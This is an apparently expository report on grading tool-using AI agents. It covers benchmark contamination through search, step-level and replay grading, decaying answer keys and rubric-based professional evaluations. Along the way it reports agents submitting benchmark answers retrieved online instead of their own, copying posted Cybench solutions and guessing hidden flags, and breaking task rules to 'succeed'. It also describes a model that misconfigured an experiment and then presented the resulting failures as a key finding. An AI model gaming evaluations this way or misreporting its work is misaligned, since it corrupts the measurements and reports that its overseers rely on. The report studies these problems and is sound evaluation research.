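A search tool can return the benchmark itself. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three agents from the search company Perplexity on public question sets and logged every source they retrieved. The agents retrieved copies of about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, from Hugging Face. They also did so for 2% to 4% of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and about 1% of SimpleQA, which asks for short facts. In one run, an agent calculated its own answer, found a different one in an uploaded copy of the exam and submitted that instead.

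When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions, accuracy fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, a leak affecting 3.4% of the questions would raise the overall score by only about half a point, which could decide a close ranking but not much more. Other websites may also leak answers, and blocking Hugging Face doesn't prevent that.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much more leakage in medical exam questions, which revision websites and forums often copy. They distinguish three kinds of leak. In the mildest, the search results merely include a page about the benchmark. In the second, the agent finds the question but not the answer, and in the third it finds both. On MedMCQA, which uses questions from Indian medical entrance exams, their main test agent found the answer to nearly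 a quarter of the questions.

How much leaks raise scores is harder to establish. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another exam set. But it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so leaks can have added very little. Wang and colleagues report that leaks can raise performance by up to 4%. That figure matches a gap on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions without any sign of a leak. Some of this gap may come from difficulty, because the two scores cover different sets of questions. The detection method also identified only three of the 149 questions for which the agent found leaked answers, and copying three answers adds at most about 2 points.

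Long answers don't prevent copying, because an agent that finds a 20-digit key can copy it as easily as a short one. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own test logs for cheating in late 2025. In the logs from Cybench's security challenges, every model tried to guess a hidden string at least once, and no guess succeeded. But GPT-5 solved tasks in three runs, and OpenAI's o3 in one, by finding solutions that competitors had posted online.

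Cutting off the internet doesn't stop every leak either. CAISI's agents once found a Cybench solution in a configuration file that the testers had left accessible. A model that recognises a benchmark question may even search for the answer key deliberately. Designers can keep the questions private, as Nath and colleagues did with ToolComp to delay contamination, or give agents a fixed collection of documents that doesn't contain the benchmark. If a task needs the live web, they can block known copies of the benchmark and publish the search logs so others can check for leaks.

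### What ToolComp's step labels add

Another approach is to grade the trajectory. Nath and colleagues used ToolComp's 1,731 step labels to test whether models can recognise a good step. They showed each model an incorrect step and the annotator's correction, asked which was better, then asked again with the order reversed. A win counted as 1, a tie as a half and a loss as 0.

Random guessing would score 50% on this test. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 80.2%, and the average across 16 models was 67.5%. Corrected for chance, these scores are about 60% and 35%, so the average model was rather poor at judging steps.

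Models that judged steps better also tended to get more final answers right. The correlation was 0.63, but with only 16 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.86. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B both scored about 70.7% on steps, yet they got 57.6% and 35.7% of the final answers right. This gap may be partly because the Llama models sometimes called tools in the wrong format. Because the correlation compares whole models, and generally stronger models tend to do better on both tests, it doesn't show that a right answer on a particular task came from good steps.

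Nath and colleagues' second experiment tested whether step labels help in choosing among runs. They trained two kinds of reward model, one on whole runs labelled as good or bad and the other on labelled individual steps. A small Llama model then attempted each ToolComp question 50 times. The researchers repeatedly drew 30 of these runs and checked whether the one with the highest score had the right answer. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct run 42.65% of the time, compared with 23.89% for the one trained on whole runs.

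To rank runs with a step-based model, the researchers had to combine its step scores into one number. On runs from a fine-tuned Llama model, ranking by the highest step score picked a correct run 60.25% of the time, compared with 25.74% for the average score, 23.68% for the lowest score and 23.06% for the product of the scores. The model trained on whole trajectories picked a correct run roughly 49% of the time, so the step-based model did better only with the highest score.

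Two runs with invented scores show why:

| Run | Step scores | Average | Lowest | Product | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an error, fixes it and answers correctly | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| Looks reasonable but answers wrongly | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.7 |

Of the ways to combine a run's step scores, only taking the highest picks the correct run. Nath and colleagues found that the average and the lowest score heavily penalised runs that had recovered from a mistake, and that the product favoured short runs. The highest-scoring step also tended to come late in the run, when the agent had already seen most of the tool results, so its score is close to a judgment of the outcome.

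This is a reason not to mark every step and average the marks. Averaging would penalise agents for correcting themselves, which users want them to do. Taking the highest step score works for choosing among many attempts at the same question, but not for deciding whether a run passes, because one sensible search could then pass a failed run. The researchers also compared the scoring methods on ToolComp itself, so the best method's lead may be slightly too large, though hardly by enough to explain a gap of over 30 points.

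A benchmark can still report a separate process score. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had five models trade in live markets with simulated money for 30 days. Among the agents with extra tools, Grok 4.20 earned the highest return but had the lowest score for tool use, and about a third of its tool calls were invalid. This contrast is weak evidence about benchmarks with an answer key, because a month's trading profit depends heavily on luck. But it shows why a designer shouldn't infer good tool use from a result the agent only partly controls.

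### When several routes are valid

The main objection to step checks is that a task can have several correct solutions. In the question about Japan's population, one agent might look up the birth rate first, and another might start with the population. A third might find the yearly rate of change in a table and never need the birth rate. A grader that required the reference steps in order would fail at least two of the three.

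Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) show in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* that such a grader can completely miss a recovery. They gave five open models tasks of up to eight steps and compared every step with a fixed reference trajectory by exact match. After an agent's first error, none of the 869 later steps counted as correct, and none of the 580 steps checked for recovery returned to the reference path. The tools used hidden constants, so an agent that had left the reference path could not work out the values it was supposed to have next. The scoring rule therefore guaranteed a result of zero, which doesn't show that the agents were incapable of recovering.

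One reply is to allow for other orders of the steps. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) prompts a model to list every order that would still lead to the correct answer. This method would accept the agent that started with Japan's population, but not the one that used a different table.

*AgentProcessBench* (2026) grades each step by what it contributes to the task, instead of comparing it with a reference path. A step earns credit if it clearly moves the task forward, which includes spotting and correcting an earlier error. Agents are therefore not penalised for recovering from mistakes, but a person or model has to judge every step, and the ToolComp results suggest that a model may not do this reliably.

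### Replaying the run in VAKRA

Naik, Murthi and colleagues (2026), in *VAKRA*, compare what the agent found out instead of the steps it took. Their benchmark, from IBM, has over 8,000 tools that draw on databases in 62 domains. Some tasks also require searching documents. Grading has up to three stages, and a run that fails one stage doesn't go on to the next:

1. The grader repeats all the agent's tool calls and collects the results. A program checks whether they contain everything that the reference solution found. If this is unclear, a model judge decides.
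2. A model judge checks that the final answer agrees with the key and that the tool results support it.
3. If the task restricts which sources the agent may use, a program checks that it didn't consult a forbidden one.

The first stage accepts the required facts in any order. It also catches an agent that remembered or guessed the answer, because the supporting facts would be missing from its tool results. Replaying works because IBM hosts the databases itself and the same call returns the same result, whereas a repeated search on the live web could return something else.

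IBM's *Introducing VAKRA* claims that the replay verifies every intermediate step, which overstates what the first stage does. An agent can make many pointless calls and still pass if the required facts are somewhere in the results. An unexpected route can also prevent the program from finding a full match. The agent that finds Japan's yearly rate of change directly never retrieves the birth rate, so the judge would have to decide.

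IBM Research's *VAKRA*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, describes a more lenient rule than the paper's. If the tool results don't match, a judge compares the final answer with the key, and a correct answer passes if the agent's own tool results support it. An agent that took an unforeseen route could therefore fail under the paper's rule but pass on the leaderboard, so scores from the two may not be comparable.

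The best model in the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, succeeded on 70.4% of the tasks that need a single call to a specialised tool. Its success rate fell to 52.4% on chains of such calls and 26.0% on the tasks that add document search and restrictions on sources. On the single-call tasks, it chose the right tool and inputs 81.8% of the time. Grading only the tool calls would have passed all of those runs, but about one in seven failed because the final answer was wrong or the tool result didn't support it.

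The third stage avoids most of the objection about valid routes, because it rules out particular actions and leaves the rest of the route open. It also catches rule-breaking that no answer key can detect. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls it "corrupt success" when an agent completes a task by breaking the rules. For example, an agent might refund the right amount without checking the customer's identity, and both the amount and the database would look correct. Some VAKRA tasks forbid a source that the agent doesn't need, so the correct answer is the same either way. Only the record of tool calls can show whether the agent obeyed the restriction.

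## Whether the answer stays correct across sources and over time

VAKRA's grader can replay an agent's tool calls because the databases stay the same, but live search may return different results each time. Two websites can give different populations for the same country, and a share price can change between the day a designer records the correct answer and the day an agent takes the test. This is a disadvantage of numeric answers, since populations, prices and temperatures vary like this, while a paper's title or a founder's birthplace usually doesn't. Some answers that are names also change, such as the holder of an office, and a grader can't account for that with a numeric tolerance.

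### Disagreement between sources

Nath and colleagues gave ToolComp's exact-match program a numeric tolerance because online sources vary. For their question about Japan's population, the corrected run uses a 2023 figure of 124.62 million from the statistics website Statista, while the model's faulty program had used 124.352 million, the Japanese government's own estimate for October of that year. The two figures differ by 0.2%, as do the resulting projections of 118.41 and 118.15 million. Without a tolerance, an agent that used the government's figure would fail.

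The birth and death rates are a bigger problem. The corrected run takes them from Wikipedia, and they imply that Japan loses about 636,000 people in the first year. But the model's first search had already returned a Nippon.com article that put the natural decline in 2023 at over 800,000. At that rate of decline, the population after ten years is at most 116.8 million, or 1.3% below the answer key. A tolerance of 3% would accept this answer and still reject one from an agent that skipped the projection, which would be about 5% too high.

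The disagreement would matter far more if the question asked how many people Japan will lose. The answer key would be 6.2 million, and an agent that relied on Nippon.com would answer 7.8 million, which is 25% more.

### How the last operation changes the tolerance

Suppose two countries have populations of 10.00 and 9.80 million, and sources differ by up to 0.5% either way on each figure. The table shows how these differences affect the answers to five possible questions.

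| Question | Answer | Possible range | Tolerance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined population | 19.80 million | 19.70 to 19.90 million | 0.5% |
| Ratio of the first to the second | 1.020 | 1.010 to 1.031 | 1% |
| Difference | 0.20 million | 0.10 to 0.30 million | 50% |
| Percentage by which the first is larger | 2.0% | 1.0% to 3.1% | 50% |
| Which country is larger | The first | The first | None |

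When an agent divides two numbers, their relative errors roughly add up, so two errors of 0.5% give at most about 1%. Subtraction adds the absolute errors instead, which here come to almost 0.10 million. That is small next to 10 million but half of the answer. The second and fourth questions are nearly the same, but one needs a tolerance 50 times as large because subtracting 1 from the ratio leaves a much smaller number with the same absolute error.

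These are worst cases, in which one source is too high and the other too low. If an agent takes both figures from a source that overstates every population by 0.5%, the ratio is exactly right and the difference is off by only 0.5%. Requiring a single source for both figures therefore helps a lot when the last step is a subtraction.

Changes over time have the same effect. At Japan's rate of population decline, a 10% tolerance would keep an answer key for an undated population question valid for about 20 years. But if the first country in the table grew by 1% a year and the second stayed the same, the difference between their populations would rise from 0.20 to 0.30 million within a year, an increase of 50%.

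The name in the last row stays correct in all these cases only because the gap between the two populations is wide enough. If the second country had 9.95 million people, sources could differ on which country was larger.

### Which of ToolComp's tools return live data

Four of ToolComp's 11 tools depend directly on the day of the call. They return today's date, the current weather, intraday share prices, and daily share prices for a number of days counted back from today. The intraday tool can also return prices for a specified past month. Google results, Wikipedia pages, and some Wolfram Alpha answers can change at any time. For example, Nath and colleagues illustrate Wolfram Alpha with a query about Ronaldo's age.

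The past-weather tool takes a start and end date, so it should give the same figures each time. Ticker symbols change occasionally. Only the calculator and Python are fully repeatable, as long as the Python program doesn't read the clock.

The worked examples for ToolComp's judge include a question about San Francisco's current temperature, with a key of 78. The judge has a 10% tolerance, so it accepts anything from 70.2 to 85.8, and an agent that correctly reported 60 degrees on a cooler day would fail. A tolerance in degrees would suit temperatures better than a percentage, which allows a different margin depending on the scale. At 78°F, 10% is 7.8°F, or 4.3°C, but the same temperature in Celsius is 25.6°, where 10% is only 2.6°C. At 1°C, the margin is a tenth of a degree.

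Nath and colleagues reran any prompt on which a tool failed because of heavy load, which deals with outages but not with changed data. Scale AI's leaderboard later added models released up to February 2025. The older models' scores on it match those in the paper to two decimal places, so Scale AI evidently did not rerun them. If any answer keys had gone out of date by then, the benchmark was slightly harder for the newer models.

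### Whether a single digit absorbs small changes

The Amazing Agent Race also uses live tools. Reducing the result to one digit does not absorb small changes in what the tools return, although Kim and colleagues argue that it does. If an elevation difference changes from 161 to 162 metres, the last digit goes from 1 to 2 and the digital root from 8 to 9. For positive whole numbers, the last digit stays the same only if the change is a multiple of 10, and the digital root only if it is a multiple of 9, so any change from 1 to 8 alters both. A tolerance of 1% would have accepted 162 in place of 161, but once the results are reduced to one digit, a checker cannot tell that they were close.

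Rounding could keep the answer stable. If the program divided both differences by 100 and rounded to the nearest whole number before the reduction, each would become 2, although results near 150 could still round to either 1 or 2.

Stored tool outputs could also keep the answer correct over time, but only if the agents received them. Kim and colleagues store the outputs from the run that produced the answer key, so every agent is scored against the same key and anyone can rescore its answer later. However, the agents had internet access and called the live services, so the data they receive can change after the key is fixed.

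The paper also counts changing data as protection against memorised answers. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that answers are stable, because when a value has changed enough to make a memorised answer wrong, the correct digit has usually changed too.

Kim and colleagues describe 15 of their 17 tool-chain templates as stable, excluding only those that use share or cryptocurrency data. But their list has four such templates, which leaves 13. The stability of several of those is also doubtful, since one returns a place's rating on Google Maps, another counts nearby attractions, and a third gives a driving time. Three of the four kinds of branch in the branching tasks use a rating, a count of places or a population, so a single new café could change the result.

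The results neither confirm nor rule out an effect from changing data. Overall accuracy was 40.2% on tasks with a date calculation and 22.5% on tasks with a place rating, and the best agents also did better on the date tasks. But accuracy was about as low, at 22.2%, on tasks with historical weather, which should not change. Kim and colleagues blame badly formatted inputs. They could check for changed data by rerunning the hidden solutions with the live tools on the day of a test.

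The answers to longer tasks are more likely to go out of date because they usually depend on more values. If an answer depends on 12 values, and each independently has a 2% chance of changing within a year, the chance that all 12 stay the same is 0.98¹² ≈ 78%.

### Benchmarks that have already decayed

The largest reported failure of live tools is in ToolBench, which uses thousands of commercial APIs. *StableToolBench* reports that in early 2024, only 44.4% of the calls GPT-4 Turbo wrote to these APIs succeeded. Some calls failed because they lacked authorisation or because the local documentation contained errors, so not all the failures were due to APIs that had stopped working since the benchmark's release. There is also no equivalent count from the release date. When the researchers repeated four of the original tests with the same model versions, all four scores were lower than those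 published months earlier.

Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem in OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. By July 2025, changes to websites' layouts, addresses or functions had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section, because the grading code looked for particular elements on a page.

Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 percentage points. Because 13 of the 46 tasks (28%) were broken, that is the largest loss possible, and it requires that the agent would pass all 13 if they worked. An agent that would pass half of them loses about 14 points.

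Neither case shows that numeric answers decay faster than names. In ToolBench the tools stopped responding, which would affect any type of answer. In OSWorld the grader depended on the structure of web pages, and an agent asked for a figure from a redesigned page might still have found it.

### Dating the question and naming the source

Adding a year fixes most undated questions. One of ToolComp's printed examples is about how many two-inch boxes fit into the biggest U-Haul truck "as of 2024". A larger truck introduced later won't change the answer, but the agent will still have to find the old dimensions after the company updates its website. Adding a date doesn't work with some tools. ToolComp's current-weather tool, for example, returns no historical data, so a task that requires it can't be about a fixed day in the past.

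Sources can also disagree even when a question specifies a date. The reference answer to the truck question is 356,132, or 158 × 46 × 49, which are presumably the numbers of boxes that fit along the length, width and height. If another website listed a width two inches larger, one more row would fit and the answer would rise by 7,742 boxes, or 2.2%.

When sources disagree, naming one in the question settles which answer is correct, but makes the task easier. The answer can still change later, because publishers revise old figures. For example, many data services adjust past prices after a share split, so even the closing price on a fixed date can change. The question can instead name a specific edition or an archived copy of the page.

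Both remedies work against the wish to keep answers out of models' memory, which is why LiveBrowseComp relied on recent facts.

### Freezing pages and tool responses

Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the whole environment when a benchmark is released, and advise against using websites that keep changing. Freezing is simplest when the task uses fixed files, such as DABstep's payments table or the scanned Treasury archive. The answer key then stays correct as long as the files don't change, but the benchmark no longer tests search on the open web.

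StableToolBench tries to keep the variety of real APIs by putting a virtual server between the agent and the tools. The server handles each call in up to three steps:

1. It looks for a stored response to the same tool with the same inputs. By February 2024 it had about 165,000 of these.
2. If there is none, it calls the real API.
3. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo invents a response from the tool's documentation and up to five stored examples.

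The server saves new responses, so the next agent to make the same call gets the same reply. The benchmark is still in use, and *ParaTool* (2026) adopts it as a reproducible test.

This design suits a benchmark in which a model judges whether the agent handled the request, but it would be a poor basis for numeric answer keys. If the real service is gone and the simulator makes up a population figure, an agent that uses the figure correctly still gets the wrong answer, and saving the simulator's response preserves the error for later runs.

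Better simulators only partly reduce the problem. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 95,000 requests and responses, most of them real. They compared its output with real responses using BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. On successful calls to APIs it had seen in training, the simulator scored 74 to 86, compared with 10 to 15 for GPT-4o. The simulator scored only 36 on APIs it had not seen. Even a high score is weak evidence that a numeric answer is correct, because a response can match the real one in every word and still contain the wrong figure.

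*LiveMCPBench* (2025) points out that frequent changes often make real APIs unusable in benchmarks, and builds its tools on MCP, a standard way of connecting models to software. That may keep the calls working, but the data can still change. For example, a weather service returns different readings over time even if its interface stays the same.

Storing real responses is safer than simulating them, but the designer has to store enough. If the collection holds only the pages from the reference solution, an agent that searches in different words may find nothing. The designer also has to freeze the date, because a tool such as ToolComp's daily-price lookup would otherwise request prices for days that aren't stored.

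### Recomputing keys and retiring tasks

A benchmark can keep live tools if it recomputes the answer key for every test, as Toolathlon does for its task about Nvidia's shareholders. This is easier for generated benchmarks because they already have a program that solves each task. Kim and colleagues, for example, could rerun their hidden routes instead of comparing new answers with old numbers. For questions written by people, someone has to write that program first, and a redesigned web page can break it.

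An intraday share price can also change between the agent's call and the grader's. The grader could compute the key just before and just after the run, and repeat the run if the two values differ by more than the tolerance. Even then, two agents tested in different months have different keys, and one may get an easier calculation.

If a task can't be repaired, the designer can retire it. This takes little work but changes what the benchmark measures, because tasks with live data will tend to be removed first. Removing the 13 broken tasks from OSWorld's Chrome section would leave 33 of the original 46. Old and new scores would then not be comparable, so the designer should recalculate the old scores using only the remaining tasks.

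### Measuring how fast keys go out of date

A designer choosing between these remedies needs to know how long answer keys stay correct, and the failures in ToolBench and OSWorld don't show this for each type of answer. A direct study would have people solve a sample of old tasks without seeing the key, once at the start and again at fixed intervals, such as 6, 12 and 24 months. The first round is needed because otherwise a key that was always wrong would look like one that had gone out of date.

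For each mismatch, the researchers would record whether the fact had changed, a publisher had revised it, the page had disappeared or a tool had stopped working. They would report results separately for names, dates, measured quantities and prices, and for dated and undated questions. For numbers, they should also publish the size of the change, so readers can see how many answer keys would still be correct at a tolerance of 1% or 5%.

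With 100 answers that are names and 100 that are numbers, the study could detect a large gap. If 5% of the names and 20% of the numbers were out of date after a year, the 15-point difference would be about three times its standard error. Some questions should ask for both types of answer, such as which of two countries has more people and by how many. Otherwise, a difference might arise only because designers tend to ask for names in history and numbers in finance.

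ToolComp could provide a first measurement of how often answers become outdated once Nath and colleagues release it, because its answer keys will be about two years old. The four-model comparison they used to find wrong keys would also be an easy way to find outdated ones. If several current models agree on an answer that differs from the key, a person should solve the task again.

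## Whether tasks with checkable answers represent real work

Fixed data and dated questions keep an answer key correct but limit what a designer can ask. People also want agents to write reports, analyse markets and plan projects, and these tasks have no single right answer. Critics of short-answer benchmarks therefore doubt that the scores reliably indicate how well agents do such work.

### What a single answer leaves out

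*APEX-Agents* (2026) describes existing agent tests as often "narrowly scoped, highly contrived" and limited to simple tasks. It introduces 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and law. In the *DAYJOB* (2026) benchmark, tasks end in work products such as appeal letters, audit workpapers and credit memos.

A credit memo advises a bank on whether to lend to a company. An agent writing one might calculate the company's debt ratio correctly but overlook a lawsuit or recommend a loan that its own figures don't support. If the answer key contained only the ratio, the agent would pass in both cases.

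Questions written to have numeric answers can also be artificial. Nobody needs to know how many square inches larger Texas would be on an imaginary map, or the last digit of a difference in elevation.

Checkable tasks may be easier for agents because they are precisely specified. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the engineer Tom Adamczewski describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. They can run the original and compare outputs, so they know how much progress they have made and can keep working for a very long time. One program they rebuilt had about 16,000 lines, which Adamczewski guesses would take an engineer several weeks. The writer of a credit memo has no original to compare it with. If agents do best on precisely specified tasks, short-answer benchmarks will tend to overstate how well agents do other work.

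### How rubric grading works

Rubric grading allows for many acceptable versions of a piece of work. For the credit memo, it would go like this:

1. An expert writes criteria that a judge can check one at a time. The memo must give the right debt ratio, mention the lawsuit and make a recommendation that fits the figures.
2. The agent does the work and submits the memo.
3. A person or a model judge decides whether the memo meets each criterion.
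4. A program combines the verdicts into a score and applies a pass mark.

*GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of professional questions about spreadsheets, uses the simplest scoring rule. Each of K criteria gets a verdict g of 0 or 1, and the score is their average:

r = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

The agent passes only if r = 1. The judge reads only the agent's written reply and ignores any files the agent made, because the benchmark tests whether the agent understood the spreadsheet.

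Scale AI, the company behind ToolComp, uses a more lenient rule in a newer tool-use benchmark, *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026). It has 1,000 tasks that experts wrote for 220 real tools. The agent sees about 15 tools per task and needs about four of them. Each task has a list of facts, 4.7 on average, that any correct answer should contain. A model judge gives each fact 1 point if the answer contains it, 0.5 if the answer partly contains it and 0 otherwise. The agent passes a task if its average is at least 0.75, whatever steps it took.

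The pass mark greatly affects scores. Suppose a task has four facts and an agent gets each one right 80% of the time, independently and with no half points. It would pass 82% of such tasks under the MCP-Atlas rule, which allows one of the four to be wrong, but only 41% if all four had to be right. *APEX-Agents* and *DAYJOB* require every criterion, so their scores are not comparable with those from MCP-Atlas. The MCP-Atlas rule also gives every fact the same weight, so an agent could get the most important figure wrong and still pass.

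MCP-Atlas grades with a rubric, but its criteria are short factual answers, much like ToolComp's, with several per task instead of one. These answers can go out of date because the tools return live data. The format would work for checking the debt ratio and the lawsuit in the credit memo, but not for judging whether the recommendation is sensible.

### Expert comparisons in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, relies even less on an answer key. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations, and each is based on work that a professional has done. The results are files such as slide decks, spreadsheets and design drawings. In the public subset of 220 tasks, the median task takes a professional five hours.

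The main results come from comparisons rather than a rubric. An expert in the occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The score is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers the model's work to the professional's, or the share in which the expert judges it at least as good. A win rate against a professional means more than ToolBench's win rate against another agent, but it doesn't show that the work was free of errors.

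This grading is expensive. The researchers ran each model three times per task and had three experts grade each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model on the public subset. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The benchmark's estimates of task value imply a wage of about $42 an hour, so grading one model separately would cost at least $83,000. The cost per model would be lower if experts ranked several models' work in one sitting. Grading by program, as in TreasuryQA Bench, costs almost nothing.

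OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% between two experts. Each grader's verdict counts as 1 if they prefer the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if they prefer the professional's, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. Two graders tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. Corrected for that, agreement is about 31% for the automated grader and 42% for the experts, so even experts often disagreed. The automated grader did worse on the output of OpenAI's stronger models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own work. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some of which need internet access or programming languages other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

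Random disagreement between experts partly averages out over 1,980 comparisons, but shared preferences, such as a preference for good presentation, do not. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. One prompt told it to check its files more carefully, and much of the advice was about layout. This prompt removed the black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs and raised its win rate by five percentage points. A client would probably value that improvement, but it is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 combines tools.

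GDPval also simplifies work. The agent gets everything it needs in one request, and experts rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified. The benchmark leaves out work that depends on proprietary software, personal data or talking to colleagues. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers removed context from the prompts.

### Agreement between rubric judges and people

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compares the scores of experts, who first wrote their own rubrics, with those of a model judge that applied automatically generated rubrics to business cases. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.54. The judge's score was within ten percentage points of the expert's in 40% of cases, while two experts were that close in 46.7%. Neither figure is high, but the judge was nearly as close to the experts as they were to each other.

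RAND, a research institute, found that grading with a single rubric sometimes matched or beat non-experts, which is a low standard for professional work.

In MCP-Atlas, three model judges scored the same runs. The average pass rate was 65.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge, 63.9% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 62.3% with GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 came second, fifth or third, depending on the judge. Bandi and colleagues sensibly treat such small changes in rank as uncertainty in the grading. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because model judges often make the same mistakes.

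Better software can make an automated judge more accurate. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, collected human verdicts on 2,464 criteria from 24 investment-banking tasks and compared four automated graders. With a cheap model, their own grader had an F1 score of 0.864, slightly above the 0.852 of the best existing grader, at a fifth of the cost. With more capable models, it improved F1 by over 0.12.

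A judge's small errors add up when an agent has to meet every criterion. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a piece of work meets, and the errors are independent, perfect work passes 82% of the time with 20 criteria and 37% of the time with 100. The average score would fall by only one percentage point. An all-or-nothing rubric therefore needs a far more accurate judge than an average score does.

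### How much a final figure can test

Defenders of numeric answers reply that an agent must complete many steps to reach the right number. To give a company's debt ratio, it has to find the accounts, choose the right year, decide what counts as debt and do the division. Nath and colleagues deliberately put little weight on format in ToolComp, and Bandi and colleagues want their scores to be independent of an answer's length or polish. GDPval's formatting result supports this approach, since grading a finished document measures presentation together with tool use.

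MCP-Atlas also gives some evidence that factual tasks test more than tool calls. A model sorted about 6,900 failures by cause and attributed 63.3% to problems such as misunderstanding the task, stopping too early or combining the evidence wrongly. Combining the evidence wrongly accounted for 20% of GPT-5.5's failures and 25% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Anyone writing a report needs to avoid the same mistakes. However, some of the model's labels may be wrong, and the tasks did not ask for long reports.

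Much analytical work ends in a figure. DABstep's questions about fees came from staff at a payments company, who needed the answers. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) describes answer checking as suitable for well-defined outputs of this kind. Even when the figure is only part of the result, it has to be right. A credit memo with the wrong debt ratio is a bad memo, however well it reads. So if a numeric task resembles the job, failing it is better evidence about an agent's professional work than passing it.

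*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tries to combine realistic work with objective grading. It has over 1,000 tasks from 55 fields, developed with more than 250 experts. Dawn Song, quoted in *AI #172*, says that each task comes from a real project an expert had completed and that no human judges are involved. On the hardest tier, agents passed fewer than 1% of tasks on average, so tasks with checkable results can be hard. A low pass rate doesn't prove that the tasks are sound, though, because agents also fail faulty tasks. Projects with a definite outcome are easier to turn into checkable tasks, so the benchmark may still leave out open-ended work.

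Rubric grading doesn't make the selection of tasks representative either. The professionals who wrote the GDP.xlsx tasks started from work where leading models had failed, so scores on those tasks probably understate how well agents handle everyday spreadsheets. Many complaints about numeric benchmarks are about which tasks the designer included rather than how they are graded.

### Epoch AI's hand-graded comparison

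In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research design. Each of six models got a workspace, a Google account and about the same context as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the rubric items on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise every piece of work if an employee submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An answer key would not have helped, because nobody knows the result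 of a new experiment in advance.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the comparison in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. But when graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard for employees.

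The result shows that two models with nearly the same index score can differ considerably on a particular set of professional tasks. It doesn't show that a numeric tool-use benchmark would have missed the difference, because the index also covers other abilities, and a tie can hide different strengths. For example, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had the highest mathematics score on record but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

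The sample is probably also small. If the November test had about as many tasks as the October one, each task was worth around nine points, so the gap amounts to less than two tasks. The mismatch went the other way in October, when GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by three points on the index but tied with it on the graded work.

Models also rank differently on other professional tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. So the 17-point gap may depend as much on the kind of work Epoch AI does as on the difference between benchmarks and real work.

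### What a correlation study would need

A benchmark can represent real work in two senses. Its scores might match the share of real jobs an agent can do, or they might only rank agents in the right order.

AI agents' scores on short-answer benchmarks are clearly higher than their success rates on some kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 84.3% of BrowseComp's questions correctly, but only 8.3% of its projects were good enough in the Remote Labor Index, where people compare an agent's freelance projects with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the 8.3% figure and a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Many of the projects involve 3D design, video or audio, so the gap reflects different skills as well as different grading.

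No published study seems to directly correlate scores on a short-answer tool-use benchmark with scores on graded professional work, which would show whether the ranking carries over. The closest is probably *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), which compares synthetic benchmarks for individual occupations with GDPval scores for the same occupations and finds an average rank correlation of 0.67. The synthetic benchmarks did at least as well as existing capability benchmarks in most cases, but they were not short-answer tests of tool use.

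*Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, shows that it is practical to test one model on both kinds of task. It reports scores on an Arabic version of GAIA, graded by near-exact match, and on GDPval's public tasks, graded by rubric. A correlation study would need both scores for many models, all running in the same agent software. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.67 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.32 to 0.86. With 50 models, the interval narrows to about 0.48 to 0.80.

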